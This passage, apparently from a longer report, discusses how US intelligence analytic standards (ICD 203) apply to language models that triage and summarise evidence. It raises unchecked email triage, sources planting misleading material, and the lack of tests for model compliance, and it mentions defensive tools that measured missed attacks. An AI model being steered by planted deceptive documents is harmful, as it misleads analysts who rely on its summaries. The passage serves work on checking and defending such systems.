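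The broader rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence last approved in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. ODNI's *Objectivity* lists the directive's main requirements, including that analysis be objective, timely and based on all available sources. Unchecked triage makes the last requirement hard to meet. When a model wrongly closes the manager's email, the analyst's report omits an available source without the analyst knowing. Checking a sample of the closed items would at least let the analyst estimate how much the model tends to miss.

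ODNI's *ICD 203* also requires analysts to describe what affects the quality and credibility of their sources, including a source's motivation, possible bias, and "possible denial and deception" (hiding information or planting something misleading). Rerunning a summary without the suspect's documents would help an analyst do this, because it shows how much the conclusion depends on a source with a motive to mislead.

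These standards set out what good analysis should contain, but they don't include a test for a language model. An American Air Force intelligence unit asked in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* how anyone could verify that a model's summaries comply with the directive, but the document offers no measurements. The tests of GEO Defender, BiasDef, Canale's pipeline and corroboration scoring measured citations, slant, missed attacks and correct answers rather than compliance.

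In established practice, analysts guard against deception by first considering the adversary's position. They ask whether the other side has the motive, means and opportunity to deceive, whether it controls the source, and whether independent evidence agrees. The shipping manager has a motive, wrote the emails and had years to prepare them. An analyst can work that out before reading the emails, but a triage model that receives only the text of an email can't take it into account.
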